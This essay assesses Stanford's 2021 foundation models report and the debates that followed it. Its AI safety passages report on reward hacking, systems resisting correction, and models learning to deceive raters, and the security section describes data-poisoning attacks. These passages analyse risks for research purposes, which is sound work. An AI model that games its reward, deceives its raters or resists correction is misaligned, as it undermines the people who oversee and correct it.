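# Stanford's 2021 foundation models report as a model for launching a research field

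## What the report said and how it was made

In August 2021 more than 100 researchers at Stanford University published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a 200-page report on AI models that one organisation trains once, at great expense, and many others use for their own tasks. The researchers named these "foundation models", argued that they were changing how people build AI, and listed open research questions about them. Stanford announced a new Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) the same month and held a public workshop the following week. Together, the report, centre and workshop amounted to an attempt to start a research field.

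### Training once, adapting many times

A team building a program to sort film reviews into friendly and hostile ones would once have collected thousands of reviews, paid people to label them, and trained a model on the result. The next task needed a new set of labels. With pretraining, developers first train a model on a general task, often one of no practical use in itself, and then adapt it to the task they care about, which researchers call the downstream task. Computer-vision researchers had worked this way for at least a decade before the report, pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. But someone still had to pay for the labels, which limited how much data a model could learn from.

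Self-supervised learning removes most of that limit, because software creates the training task from unlabelled data. For BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, the training program hid words in sentences, and the model learned to predict them from the words on either side. The hidden word is the correct answer, so almost any text can be used for training. Developers then adapted BERT by fine-tuning, a shorter second round of training on examples of the downstream task.

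OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, to predict the next word. It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. People could adapt it to a task without further training by describing the task in a prompt. According to Bommasani and colleagues, nobody had specifically trained GPT-3 for this ability or expected it.

The report defines a foundation model as any model trained on broad data at scale that people can adapt to a wide range of downstream tasks, which covers both cases. On the report's web page, Bommasani and colleagues add that the training generally uses self-supervision, so self-supervision is typical but not required. A foundation model doesn't have to be a language model either. A third example, CLIP, learned from pairs of images and text.

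The definition sets no threshold for how broad the data or how wide the range of tasks must be. Rishi Bommasani, the lead author, partly conceded this in Stanford's *Podcast episode* (2022), where he described the data as broad "for some sense of 'broad'" and suggested that a change in how people work might characterise these models as well as any technical test could. The authors did not present the technology as new, since neural networks and self-supervised learning had existed for decades. The change was in scale, which they attributed to faster hardware, far more training data, and the Transformer, a network design that makes good use of parallel processors.

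### Emergence and homogenization

The report's central argument rests on two concepts, emergence and homogenization. Emergence means that behaviour arises from training without anyone explicitly building it in. Homogenization is the growing use of the same few methods and models across many applications. Bommasani and colleagues describe the previous 30 years of AI as a rise in both.

Machine learning spread through AI in the 1990s. Programmers stopped writing out how to solve a problem, and the method instead emerged as an algorithm learned from examples. One generic algorithm, such as logistic regression, could now serve many applications, though for hard tasks like recognising objects, specialists still wrote code by hand to turn raw pixels into useful features. From about 2010, deep learning replaced this handwritten code. Networks trained directly on the pixels, so the features emerged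 from training too, and many applications came to share a network architecture as well as a learning algorithm.

With foundation models, whole abilities emerged, and different applications shared the same trained model. The report's main example of an emergent ability is GPT-3's response to prompts. The report dates the shift to BERT. According to its account, self-supervised language models were one subarea of natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, before 2019; afterwards, using BERT became the norm. By 2021, developers were building almost all of the best NLP systems by adapting one of a few models. Researchers were also applying similar Transformer methods to images, speech, protein sequences and organic molecules.

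Bommasani and Liang (2021) write in *Reflections on Foundation Models* that homogenization saves effort, because making one model more robust or less biased improves every application built on it. The gain is largest where data for a particular task is scarce, as in medicine or law. The danger comes from combining homogenization with emergence. Thousands of applications that share a model may also share its flaws, and if the model's behaviour emerged from training, its own developers may not know what those flaws are. Bommasani and Liang therefore conclude that "aggressive homogenization through these models is risky business", and they consider reducing this risk the central challenge for further development.

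The evidence at the time supported the claim of homogenization well, at least within NLP, where anyone could see which models people were using. The case for emergence relied heavily on GPT-3. The claim that flaws pass down to adapted models was the weakest. The report's abstract states without qualification that adapted models inherit the defects of the foundation model, but a few pages later the report allows that a model capable of toxic output might be tolerable if developers take precautions downstream. Researchers later ran experiments to test how much survives adaptation.

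Some researchers outside Stanford shared the worry about emergence. In a discussion that AIhub (2021) published that October, Carles Sierra of the Spanish National Research Council said that engineers need predictability, and that nobody understood these emergent properties well enough to build on them. Holger Hoos of Leiden University asked how safe a product could be if it rested on something so little understood. The Stanford group had likewise written that it could not say whether the foundation was trustworthy. But Sierra urged great caution in building on such models, while the Stanford group expected companies to build on them regardless and wanted to study the result.

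### From data to deployment

A model that nobody has yet adapted has no users, which makes its effects on society hard to judge. The authors deal with this by placing it in a chain of five stages:

1. Data creation. People make all the data, usually for some purpose other than training a model, and most of it is at least implicitly about people.
2. Data curation. Developers select and assemble the data into datasets, within legal and ethical limits. The authors think industry appreciates the difficulty of this and AI researchers do not.
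3. Training. This is the stage that researchers celebrate, though it is only one of five.
4. Adaptation. Developers build a working system around the model, which may include rules that restrict its output, filters for toxic text and checks against other documents.
5. Deployment. The system reaches the public, ideally a small share of users at a time, and its direct social effects begin.

The chain breaks up questions that are too big to answer whole. The question of whether a model is ethical, for example, becomes narrower questions about how people gathered the data and what safeguards others, possibly at a different company, added later. The chain also separates research from deployment. The authors propose warning labels for research models that are unfit for release, and much stricter testing and auditing for deployed ones. The stakes were already high. Google's search engine, which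 had 4 billion users according to the report, used BERT as one of its signals.

The report acknowledges that many researchers and engineers work only on training and cannot foresee every later use of a model. It recommends that they run tests that stand in for a representative set of those uses and publish the results, much as makers of metals and plastics issue data sheets for materials that other firms will turn into products.

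### How Stanford wrote it

The project grew out of an attempt to copy GPT-3. In the winter of 2020–21, two Stanford computer scientists, Christopher Ré and Percy Liang, asked why the university should not train such a model itself. Bommasani said in the Stanford interview that the team started with GPT-2 as a warm-up and expected little trouble. The work took six or seven months, and they were still working on the largest version in April 2022. Training runs that went smoothly at 124 million parameters sometimes collapsed at 355 million, a problem that published papers hardly mentioned.

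Meanwhile, the organisers were discovering how many people across the university cared about these models. Liang recalled in a 2022 episode of the CS224U Podcast that he talked to colleagues that spring, and that copying the model soon seemed only part of what mattered. An informal group of students, faculty and researchers formed in March 2021. It included people from medicine, law, economics and ethics from the beginning, and its members found large gaps in their understanding of one another's subjects. Liang asked for a one-page note on each area, but nobody kept to a page. Bommasani said that one aim at that point was to learn what everyone was thinking; the idea of a single paper became firmer as the notes grew.

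The report has 26 sections in four parts: capabilities, applications, technology and society. Each section has its own named authors. Liang initiated the project and devised its framing and structure. He and Bommasani, then a doctoral student, led the decentralised writing. Bommasani also worked to hold the sections to a common standard and draw out the links between them. Drew Hudson made all the figures. According to a notice in the introduction, not every author holds every view in the text. The report took about five months to produce. Christopher Potts, a linguist who led the section on philosophy, said he would have expected it to run years late.

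Published head counts differ, mostly because some cover the report's authors and others the centre's members. The report's title page lists 114 authors. *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (2021), an announcement from the centre's parent institute, Stanford HAI, counts more than 100 scholars for the report and more than 175 researchers in at least ten departments for the centre. VentureBeat's *Foundation models risk exacerbating ML's ethical challenges* put the centre at roughly 160 students, faculty and researchers. By June 2022, Liang put the number at over 200.

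The institute announced the centre on 18 August 2021, after the report had come out. The workshop followed on 23 and 24 August. The programme from Stanford CRFM (2021) lists four keynote speakers, none of them from Stanford: Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, Yejin Choi of the University of Washington, Slav Petrov of Google and Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Mitchell's talk was titled "Cementing a Foundation of Inequity in AI", so the organisers had given a critic one of the main slots. On 18 October the centre posted Stanford CRFM's *Commentaries Responding to "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models"* (2021), alongside a reply by Bommasani and Liang. A revised version of the report appeared in July 2022.

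Su Lin Blodgett of Microsoft and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley both gave feedback on the report, sat on a workshop panel and wrote a commentary. Involving outsiders like them gave likely critics a part in the project before and after publication.

### The case for universities

Companies were building nearly all the models, but Bommasani and colleagues give two reasons for a university to take on this work. First, universities bring together the widest range of disciplines, and Bommasani and colleagues think it is too late to involve social scientists only after engineers have built the models. Second, universities exist to produce knowledge as a public good. Companies have good commercial reasons to make models accurate and efficient, but weak ones to serve unprofitable fields such as ecosystem monitoring, to account for environmental harm that falls on others, or to open up development to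 outsiders.

Limited access made it hard for academics to study foundation models. OpenAI had not released GPT-3, and let only a limited group use it through an online interface. Companies had published some finished models, such as BERT, but few academics could afford to train one or had the engineers to do it. Smaller models were a partial substitute, since some properties improve predictably with size. Other properties, including the response to prompts, had appeared only in large models, and for these, the authors wrote, "scale is needed to even ask the right questions". They suggested that governments pay for shared computing, as they did for the Hubble Space Telescope, or that volunteers lend their machines, though slow connections between home computers make that technically hard. They still expected the gap between private and open models to stay large and perhaps to grow.

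The argument about disciplines seems to me the sounder of the two, but it supports a smaller role than leadership.

The argument about disciplines is the sounder of the two, but it supports a smaller role for academia than leadership. The report concludes that industry will make the decisions about deployment and that academia can offer guidance. The struggle with GPT-2 also suggests a limited role for academia, and by 2022 Liang doubted that the centre would ever compete with OpenAI or Google on size. He saw a better opportunity in testing and documenting other people's models.

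The argument about public mission depends on independence. In the CS224U Podcast, Potts pressed Liang on this, pointing out that Stanford's students take jobs at the big technology companies and its researchers often take the companies' money. Liang called it a tough question. He answered that the centre had nothing to sell and could publicly challenge a company that ignored a private warning, though no case had yet tested this.

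### What the format bought and what it cost

Dan Jurafsky, another co-author, observed that most scientific paradigms never get a paper describing them, or get one only at the end. The Stanford group wrote theirs near the start, and a very large number of people contributed.

The report's breadth brought in experts from other disciplines. Economists wrote the section on economics, medical faculty worked on the one about medicine, and Potts begged philosophers to join his. This partly answered a complaint that Bommasani considered fair, that computer scientists work on other disciplines' problems without knowing what matters in those disciplines. Readers can also use only the section on their own field. The web page explains how to cite a single section, so a lawyer can use the eight pages on law and ignore the rest. Liang and Bommasani could have made the argument about emergence and homogenization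 in a short paper of their own, since it fills only a few pages of the introduction, but a short paper would not have given a hundred colleagues a stake in the subject. In Stanford HAI's *Percy Liang on the Center for Research on Foundation Models* (2022), Potts, who was a participant and so not a neutral judge, thought creating a multidisciplinary community was perhaps the centre's most important achievement in its first year.

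The report's unity suffered, because it uses "we" throughout but carries a notice about differing views, so a reader cannot tell whether a hundred people agree with a particular sentence or only five. Its priorities suffered more, because the 26 sections are not accompanied by any ranking of which questions are most urgent, and a funder with one grant to give would get little help. Technology has eleven sections and some 55 pages, while society has six sections and about 32 pages. Healthcare, law and education each have a section, but finance, agriculture and the natural sciences have none, although the report describes them as just as likely to be affected.

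The report runs to about 160 pages before the references. Bommasani admitted in the Stanford interview that its unfamiliar format made it harder to read. He was also frustrated that critics rarely engaged with its actual wording, and that few seemed to appreciate how sharp the criticism of the models is in the part on society, which begins on page 128.

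## Turning risks into research questions

The report covers risk in eight sections, two in the part on technology (security and AI safety) and all six in the part on society. A list of dangers is less useful to a new field than questions researchers can start work on, which specify what to measure and what result would settle them. The sections on security, inequity and the environment largely provide such questions, while those on misuse, law and economics are mostly surveys. The sections on AI safety and the ethics of scale contain some of each, and they rely most on the themes of emergence and homogenization.

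### Questions a researcher could start on

In the security section, Florian Tramèr and two co-authors compare a foundation model to an operating system. Many applications run on it, so anyone who breaks it can attack them all. An attacker might plant bad examples in the web pages that developers collect for training. Bommasani and colleagues cite an experiment on models similar to CLIP in which changing two of 3 million training examples was enough for a targeted attack. Sharing one model can also help security, because a model that resists attacks can stay resistant after adaptation. Foundation models had so far gained little protection against worst-case tampering, but CLIP performed surprisingly well when its input changed for innocent reasons, such as sketches replacing photographs. Researchers could test whether this robustness to innocent changes also helps against realistic attackers,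 who have limited time and access.

The section on inequity separates bias inside a model, such as a stereotype learned from training text, from the harm a person suffers when using a finished application. Developers may also add bias when they adapt a model, which makes responsibility hard to assign. The authors ask how closely the bias and the harm are related, and propose looking for scaling laws for bias, regularities that would let researchers measure bias in small, cheap models and predict it in large ones. Scaling laws are a good research topic for a university with little computing power. The proposed remedy for people already harmed is vaguer. These people had no established way to complain to the company that trained the underlying model, and the authors suggest copying industries in which several firms contribute to one product.

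Training and running large models also uses energy and emits carbon. The environment section recommends training where electricity is clean (Québec, with its hydroelectric dams, is the example), publishing energy use, and estimating the value *V* of a model *M* before deploying it:

*V(M) = S(M) − C(M) − E(M) − O(M)*

Here *S* is the social and environmental benefit, *C* the cost to society of the carbon, *E* the cost of the energy, and *O* other environmental damage, such as pollution from chip factories. The authors say that estimates of these terms can differ by orders of magnitude, so the formula works better as a checklist than as a calculation. Their comparison of energy use is more practical. Pretraining BERT takes a lot of energy and fine-tuning it takes little, so they estimate that using BERT takes less energy than training a new model for each task only after about 80 tasks. Researchers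 can repeat the comparison for any model whose developer publishes the figures.

### Sections that mostly survey

In the misuse section, the authors predict that foundation models will make propaganda and harassment cheaper and more convincing. One Russian operation aimed at Americans had a budget of $12.2 million in 2017, and a later campaign paid freelancers $75 to $200 an article. A few editors correcting machine-written drafts could replace most of the writers. The authors propose using the same models to detect harmful content, and expect an arms race between generators and detectors. They don't say how accurate a detector would need to be, or how to test one against an opponent who adapts.

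The section on law covers only the United States and describes disputes that courts had yet to settle, including whether it was legal to train on copyrighted text and whether the user, the application's developer or the model's provider is liable if an adapted model injures someone or discriminates. By its own account, the section only skims the surface. It gives lawyers an overview of the disputes but no research programme.

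The economics section groups foundation models with the steam engine and electricity, as a technology that changes many industries at once. The harm would come from models replacing workers instead of helping them, and from a few companies owning the models and data. About 13% of US occupations had a primary task related to writing, according to the report, with total wages of more than $675 billion. But the section ends with broad questions, such as whether few or many people will share the benefits, and includes no measure that would answer them.

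### Forecasting what a model can do

AI safety researchers study how advanced AI could cause large-scale accidents, including global catastrophes, and how to prevent them. In their section on AI safety, Alex Tamkin and three co-authors explain that this work had focused for a decade on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward. A reward only approximates what people want, so the system may find a harmful way to score well, which researchers call reward hacking. The system would also have reason to resist correction, since changing its goal would usually make the original goal harder to achieve.

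A foundation model that learns only to predict the next word may still come to pursue goals, because its training text is full of people pursuing theirs. A model may have to learn how to persuade, for example, to predict a persuasive essay well. A robot that learned by imitating videos of people might punch its operator if the videos included boxing. Language models also learn to predict true and false text alike, while users want only the truth. Bommasani and colleagues suggest steering such models with instructions in ordinary language, but warn that models may also learn deception from human data. They think deception is even more likely if developers train many systems together in simulated worlds that reward strategic skill.

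The most usable question in the section is what current models can do and what the next ones will be able to do. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* identifies three obstacles to answering it. Nobody can list every use of a general model, its abilities change unexpectedly with size, and small changes in the wording of a prompt alter its performance. GPT-3, for example, became much better at addition when users put commas in the numbers. A model may therefore fail a test only because the tester chose a poor prompt, so nobody can confidently say that a model can't do a task. Researchers could start on this with only ordinary access to a model, by varying the prompts and recording how much the scores changed.

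The discussion of catastrophe is less developed. Its best argument is about homogenization: if operators use the same model in a critical system and its backup, both could fail together. The authors also worry that institutions will use models to maximise simple measures such as profit or GDP and neglect whatever those measures leave out. They call these risks more speculative but far larger than misuse or security breaches, and give no method for estimating how likely they are.

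### The ethics of scale

Kathleen Creel and eight co-authors wrote the last of the risk sections, on the ethics of scale. They use "homogenization" more narrowly than the introduction does, to mean that the same person receives the same bad decision everywhere. This can happen even without a shared model, because shared data can have a similar effect. Models trained on ImageNet, for instance, often relied on green grass to recognise a cow. Creel and her co-authors ask how far training on similar data makes models' errors alike, and whether adapted models then fail in the same places. This is the clearest research question in the part on society, and several teams have since worked on it.

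The section also covers the power of the organisations that train the models. The authors worry that the value of data encourages organisations to collect it aggressively. Clearview AI, for example, took photographs from social media without consent to build facial recognition software, which it sold to police departments. The authors mostly propose new institutions as remedies. Developers would label each application with the model and data behind it, and users could report problems publicly. A neutral board would choose who gets early access to a model, because a company choosing for itself might pick friendly testers.

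Bommasani and colleagues firmly support releasing models openly. They argue that a government planning a disinformation campaign could build its own model, so withholding one would barely hinder it. Release mostly affects people who can use a model but can't build one, some of whom will produce spam or cheat on tests. Bommasani and colleagues judge that the benefits of outside scrutiny and wider use outweigh these harms. However, they estimate neither the benefits nor the harms, and the answer depends on how much damage a small group can do with a released model, which may change with each generation of models.

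*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* also defends refusing to build a model at all. It argues that people have reason not to build what they can't endorse, even if, as the usual objection goes, someone else will build it and probably do it worse. But it concedes that if one company goes ahead, its rivals come under pressure to follow, so refusal needs the support of professional codes, which AI lacked.

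### Five employers, one model

A calculation shows why shared errors matter. Suppose 100,000 good applicants each apply to the same five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them. That makes 50,000 wrongful rejections, whether or not the employers reject the same people.

If the errors are independent, the chance that all five employers reject a particular person is 0.1 to the fifth power, or one in 100,000. About 41,000 people receive at least one wrongful rejection, but only one is rejected by all five employers. If the employers share one model and its errors, they all wrongly reject the same 10,000 people and none of the other 90,000. An audit of any single employer would find the same 10% error rate in both cases, so researchers have to follow applicants from one employer to the next.

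In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) dispute what this kind of example seems to show, because passing a screen is different from getting a job. If the number of jobs and candidates is fixed, the same number of people end up without work whether or not employers share an algorithm. If firms hire in turn from one shared ranking, the runner-up at the first firm becomes the top candidate at the second. Creel has argued that human consideration is what gives an applicant a chance, but Hedden and Raghavan reply that being considered is usually worth little to someone who doesn't get the job. They take more seriously the concern that information is lost when one algorithm replaces several that could correct one another, although employers might in principle combine them into one.

 

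The argument is convincing about how many people are left without work, but it doesn't settle who they are or whether the same people are left without work every time.

### Measuring shared errors

The largest study of real decisions is *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes Creel, Liang and two other authors of the 2021 report. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants using their play in online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The team grouped people by how many applications they submitted, then compared the share of each group that pymetrics rejected every time with the share expected if the decisions were independent.

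The share of applicants rejected from every position was always higher than it would have been if the decisions were independent. Among people who applied to four positions, the algorithms rejected 10% from all four, compared with roughly 3% if each position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants. Among the people who applied to exactly ten positions, a group of only 522, the algorithms rejected 4% from all ten. The team also ran 939 sampled applicants through 495 of the models, and every applicant passed at least 52. In a simulation of a wider but still plausible job search, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

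These results show that some people were rejected repeatedly, but not that the rejections were errors, because the study didn't measure who would have done the jobs well. Some people may have suited few of the positions they chose. For comparison, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues used an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. In that experiment, applicants were rejected everywhere they applied as often as independent decisions would predict. But its designers made the applicants about equally appealing, which removed one ordinary reason for employers to reject the same people. The pymetrics models were also small classifiers, not foundation models.

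Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested language models directly. On one set of multiple-choice questions, given to 71 models, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more, as expected from the report's argument. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so buying from several suppliers offers less protection than it seems to. Some of the agreement may be because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others.

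The team then simulated hiring with real résumés. When 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants according to a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person. When all the firms used the same model, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because the top-ranked applicants received several offers and could choose between them. The firms did worse because they were less likely to hire the best candidates.

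Shared errors also weaken the practice of using several language models to check one another's work. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models used as judges. By the standard formula, those ten provide as much evidence as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges. In up to 28% of comparisons, ignoring the shared errors made one system look significantly better when a proper analysis found no significant difference. They suggest first checking the judges against a small set of trusted answers.

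### How safety researchers received the agenda

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, made the report a highlight of his *Alignment Newsletter*. He called its treatment of applications the most in-depth he had seen and recommended it to anyone forecasting AI's effects over the next five to ten years. He also liked the theory section's focus on how pretraining leads to good performance after adaptation. He suspected that the safety section held little new for his readers. That is a fair criticism of the section as research, but lawyers, doctors and linguists who opened the report for other reasons could still learn about the subject from it.

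In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, Jacob Steinhardt agreed that emergence and homogenization were the two most important themes, but thought the report had not followed them to their conclusions. If new abilities keep emerging, some will be dangerous and some will arrive suddenly. He gave hacking as an example, and expected deception to emerge as systems became better at planning and more aware of their surroundings. Training on human ratings would add to the incentive to deceive, because a system can earn a good rating by misleading the rater.

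He thought homogenization would slow the response, since society can't easily replace a model it has built so much on. He estimated that new abilities take six months to five years to become ubiquitous, while institutions often take years or decades to react. He therefore wanted researchers to forecast AI progress and plan a decade ahead.

The criticism is a little hard on the safety section, which does discuss deception and sudden changes in ability. But the section gave no timescale for them, and Steinhardt's timescale gave the subject an urgency that the report lacked. Hiring offers some support for his view of institutions. New York City passed a law on hiring algorithms in 2021, but according to Bommasani, Bana and colleagues it has had limited effect, partly because employers can decide whether it applies to them. Research was also slow, with the pymetrics records ending in 2022 and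 the study appearing in 2026. By then, the same team wrote in *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, companies were building new tools on language models and agents.

### Two meanings of emergence

The report's introduction uses "emergence" for anything that nobody explicitly built in, whereas Steinhardt uses it for a change in kind that results from a change in quantity, such as ice melting as the temperature rises. Such changes often happen quickly once a system passes some threshold. He pointed to GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic, which appeared with a 30-fold increase in model size.

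Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford disputed these sudden jumps in 2023. According to Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), they examined 29 ways of scoring models and found no sign of emergence in 25 of them. The other four were harsh, giving no credit for a near miss. Suppose a model must produce a five-digit answer and gets each digit right half the time. It will get the whole answer right about 3% of the time. If its accuracy on each digit rises steadily to 90%, its score on whole answers rises to 59%, and the ability seems to appear suddenly. The team could also create an apparent jump in a vision model by scoring it harshly.

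This finding challenges Steinhardt's sense of "emergent" but not the introduction's, because nobody explicitly built arithmetic into GPT-3, even if the ability improved smoothly. It challenges the safety section more, since "emergent" there describes abilities that change unexpectedly with size. But it is also partly good news for safety, because gradual improvement is easier to forecast.

Schaeffer concluded that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". This is true only if someone has chosen the right measure in advance and is tracking it. For some dangers, such as breaking into a computer, the relevant measure is all-or-nothing because an attempt either succeeds or fails. Steinhardt's case for preparing early still holds, though less strongly, because an ability that grows smoothly can surprise people who aren't measuring it.

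## Choosing a name and answering the critics

Much of the early argument about the report was over what to call the models. The organisers debated for several weeks before settling on "foundation model". Within days of the launch, critics attacked the term as misleading, as public relations and as a way of burying earlier criticism.

### How the group chose the name

The organisers first considered the names already in use, and Bommasani and Liang explain the objection to each. "Language model" was too narrow, because the group also meant models of images, code and proteins. "Self-supervised model" described only the training method. "Pretrained model" suggested that everything noteworthy happened after pretraining. Bommasani and colleagues add that these technical terms would not show people outside machine learning how much AI development had changed.

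The group considered new names, including "base model", "platform model", "inframodel", "pluripotent model" and "universal model". "General-purpose model" and "multi-purpose model" conveyed the range of uses, but not the work still needed before the model was useful. "Task-agnostic model" described how developers trained the model, but not what this meant for applications. The centre then held a tournament between the candidates, open to all its members. "Foundation model" won, although Bommasani and Liang admit that it was not everyone's favourite.

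The Stanford researchers wanted the word "foundation" to convey two ideas. A foundation comes first and is of little use until something is built on it, and a bad one endangers whatever stands on it. They avoided "foundational" because it would suggest that the models supply fundamental principles. They point out that people speak of shaky foundations but hardly of something "shaky and foundational".

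The choice was also partly promotional. In Snorkel AI's *Stanford professor discusses exciting advances in foundation model evaluation* (2024), Liang said the group felt that "language model" undersold what these models could do. Bommasani and Liang also wanted "foundation" to evoke "durable, robust, and reliable bedrock" as a goal for developers. People who know only the name get the reassuring image without the warning. Deb Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, suggested "large base models", which keeps the idea of something to build on but promises less.

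### Does the word promise too much?

In *Response on "Foundation Models"*, the Berkeley computer-vision researcher Jitendra Malik accepts the technique of pretraining a model and then fine-tuning it, which his own group helped to pioneer with ImageNet in 2014, but he objects to the word "foundation". He thinks it implies that these models can support AI research as a whole, as earlier researchers had hoped logic or expert systems would. Malik believes that intelligence develops when an agent senses and acts in a physical world, as a baby does. Because large language models have no such experience, he called them "castles in the air", though he also said they were quite useful.

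Bommasani and Liang reply that the name describes a model's role in the applications built on it, not in AI as a whole. They also say that foundation models can have some grounding in the world. Besides CLIP, they cite MERLOT, which learns from YouTube videos and their transcribed speech, and PIGLeT, which joins a language model to a neural model of how physical objects behave.

Malik had acknowledged that he might be attacking a stronger claim than the Stanford group intended, but his reading was fair, since the workshop invitation described "a sweeping paradigm shift in AI". The reply about grounding addresses only part of his point, because watching is different from acting. A model can learn from videos that cups fall off tables without ever pushing one. PIGLeT comes closest to what Malik meant, and it needed a separate component to do so.

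The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected in *Has AI found a new Foundation?* that the models were unreliable. Programmers can write a word processor because the operating system beneath it stores and retrieves files almost perfectly, but GPT-3 offered no comparable reliability. Marcus and Davis gave it a story about a thirsty person who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued that the person drinks it and dies. BERT completed both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a" with "bird". Marcus and Davis listed seven things that a foundation for AI would need, including a running record of the state of the world, common sense, and the ability to reason about what it knows. They asked why the Stanford group had chosen such a grand name when it admitted that it didn't understand the quality of its foundation.

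Bommasani and Liang answer that nobody should assume a foundation is good, and that existing models are shaky in significant ways. The dispute is about whether "foundation" describes a model's role or its quality. The word described the role accurately, at least in NLP. But the authors also chose it partly because it suggests solidity, so they can't blame readers for inferring that the models are solid.

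### What the new name left behind

Google fired Timnit Gebru, the co-leader of its AI ethics team, in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper she had written with the linguist Emily Bender and others. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* raised concerns about the environmental and social harms of ever-larger language models, and became the best-known criticism of them. In Emerging Tech Brew's *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces*, Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute called the new name "an attempt at erasure". She said that anyone who searched for "foundation model" would not find the history that included Gebru's firing.

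Bommasani and Liang concede that the name carries this risk. They think it is better to mention the history alongside the new term than to use "large language model" for things that aren't language models. They also argue that "foundation" makes the old criticisms more serious, because a flaw matters more when many applications depend on the model.

The report's citations show that Bommasani and colleagues did not hide the scholarship, which answers part of Whittaker's charge. In the revised text of July 2022, they cite the paper in their opening paragraph as an example of the intense scrutiny these models had attracted. They cite it again in the section on inequity, when discussing how developers select training data and how hard it is to document so much of it. They also cite Gebru's other work on documenting datasets and on bias in facial analysis.

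They handled the history less well. Their opening citation doesn't indicate what the paper argued. Neither the passage on naming nor the section on the ethics of scale mentions the firing. The ethics section discusses at length the power of the organisations that train these models, and a company dismissing a researcher after a dispute over such a paper would have been an obvious example. Even in their reply, Bommasani and Liang recommend highlighting the history but don't name Gebru or the paper. Whittaker's claim about motive is harder to support, since the group had a good reason to want a term that covered more than language.

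### Which failures developers have overcome

Marcus and Davis also criticized the Stanford report for "magical thinking" about how the models would improve, for neglecting ideas from other fields, for not acknowledging that the models had so far had little practical effect, and for encouraging tunnel vision. The first three criticisms are at least partly questions of fact.

Marcus and Davis's complaint that the models had changed little outside a few language applications, such as translation and web search, is now out of date. Even Liang was cautious in June 2022, when he told Stanford's CS224U Podcast that open-ended chatbots were risky and that Google's experimental one was not ready for wide release. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and chatbots and coding assistants have since become everyday tools.

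Marcus and Davis also doubted that a foundation model could work out how many Danish kroner 1,256 Indian rupees would buy. GPT-3 was bad at arithmetic and had no natural way to consult a database. Chatbots now answer such questions routinely, largely because developers have given them tools. The model looks up the exchange rate, then does the multiplication itself or runs a short program. Models have also become much better at arithmetic without tools.

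Current models also handle the fruit juice and the robin correctly. Larger models and more data helped, but developers also changed the training. In the 2022 podcast, Liang described companies fine-tuning their models on human preferences and on examples of instructions for many tasks. Because companies made these changes while scaling up, it is hard to tell how much scale alone would have achieved. The progress is much greater than Marcus and Davis expected, but much of it came from what developers added to a text predictor. Bommasani and Liang had allowed for such additions. They compared foundation models to fast, intuitive thinking and said researchers could combine them with other methods for slow, deliberate reasoning.

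That does not quite answer the charge of magical thinking. The Stanford report said, for example, that legal reasoning was probably beyond current models but seemed possible in future. It was right about the direction, since models now draft legal documents, but a forecast can come true without a good argument behind it. Marcus and Davis were complaining that the report did not explain how models would gain such abilities.

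The charge that the report neglected other fields was overstated. Marcus and Davis said it contained no suggestion of using what linguists know about language, but its section on language compares the models with children, who learn to speak from far less data, and considers what might close the gap. Psychology gets less attention; the introduction says only that it would be interesting to study how the models relate to it.

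The critics' complaint about reliability has held up best. Liang himself said in the podcast that the current generation of models "will never be correct by construction", because their behaviour comes from data rather than a design. He worried that fixing them was reactive, because developers train a model to stop doing one bad thing and it then does a different one.

Small errors add up over long tasks. In September 2026 Snorkel AI described OSWorld 2.0, a test of 108 long computer tasks. Leading AI agents, which operate the computer themselves, fully completed only 20.6% of them, taking more than 300 steps on each. If an agent gets each step right 99.5% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, its chance of completing 300 steps is 0.995 to the power of 300, or about 22%. Real agents sometimes recover, so this is only an illustration, and GPT-3 could not have attempted such work. But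 Marcus and Davis had in mind the reliability of an operating system, which would be useless if it lost one file in every 200.

### Whose research gets the money

Some objections were about research priorities, and improving the models wouldn't resolve them. Bender feared that exaggerated claims for foundation models would "suck the oxygen out of the room" for other research, a remark that Marcus and Davis quote with approval. She gave her reasons in an interview with Lynch (2022), published under the same title as her paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. She said that academic prestige goes to work that claims to be general. But a system meant for every situation would have to be fair in every situation, which she considers impossible. Researchers who build for one community can instead find out how people there will use the technology and what might go wrong. In January 2022 she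 had not yet seen a big change in funding priorities.

Malik made a similar case with more sympathy for the models. He argued that any long-term research plan has to divide effort between using methods that already work and exploring others that might. He wrote that during his forty years in AI, researchers had put too much effort into whichever approach was current and noticed the next big idea too late. He thought it sensible for Google, Facebook and Microsoft to invest in language models, but wanted universities to pursue many different ideas. One of them might be the next AlexNet, the neural network whose success in 2012 helped start the deep-learning boom.

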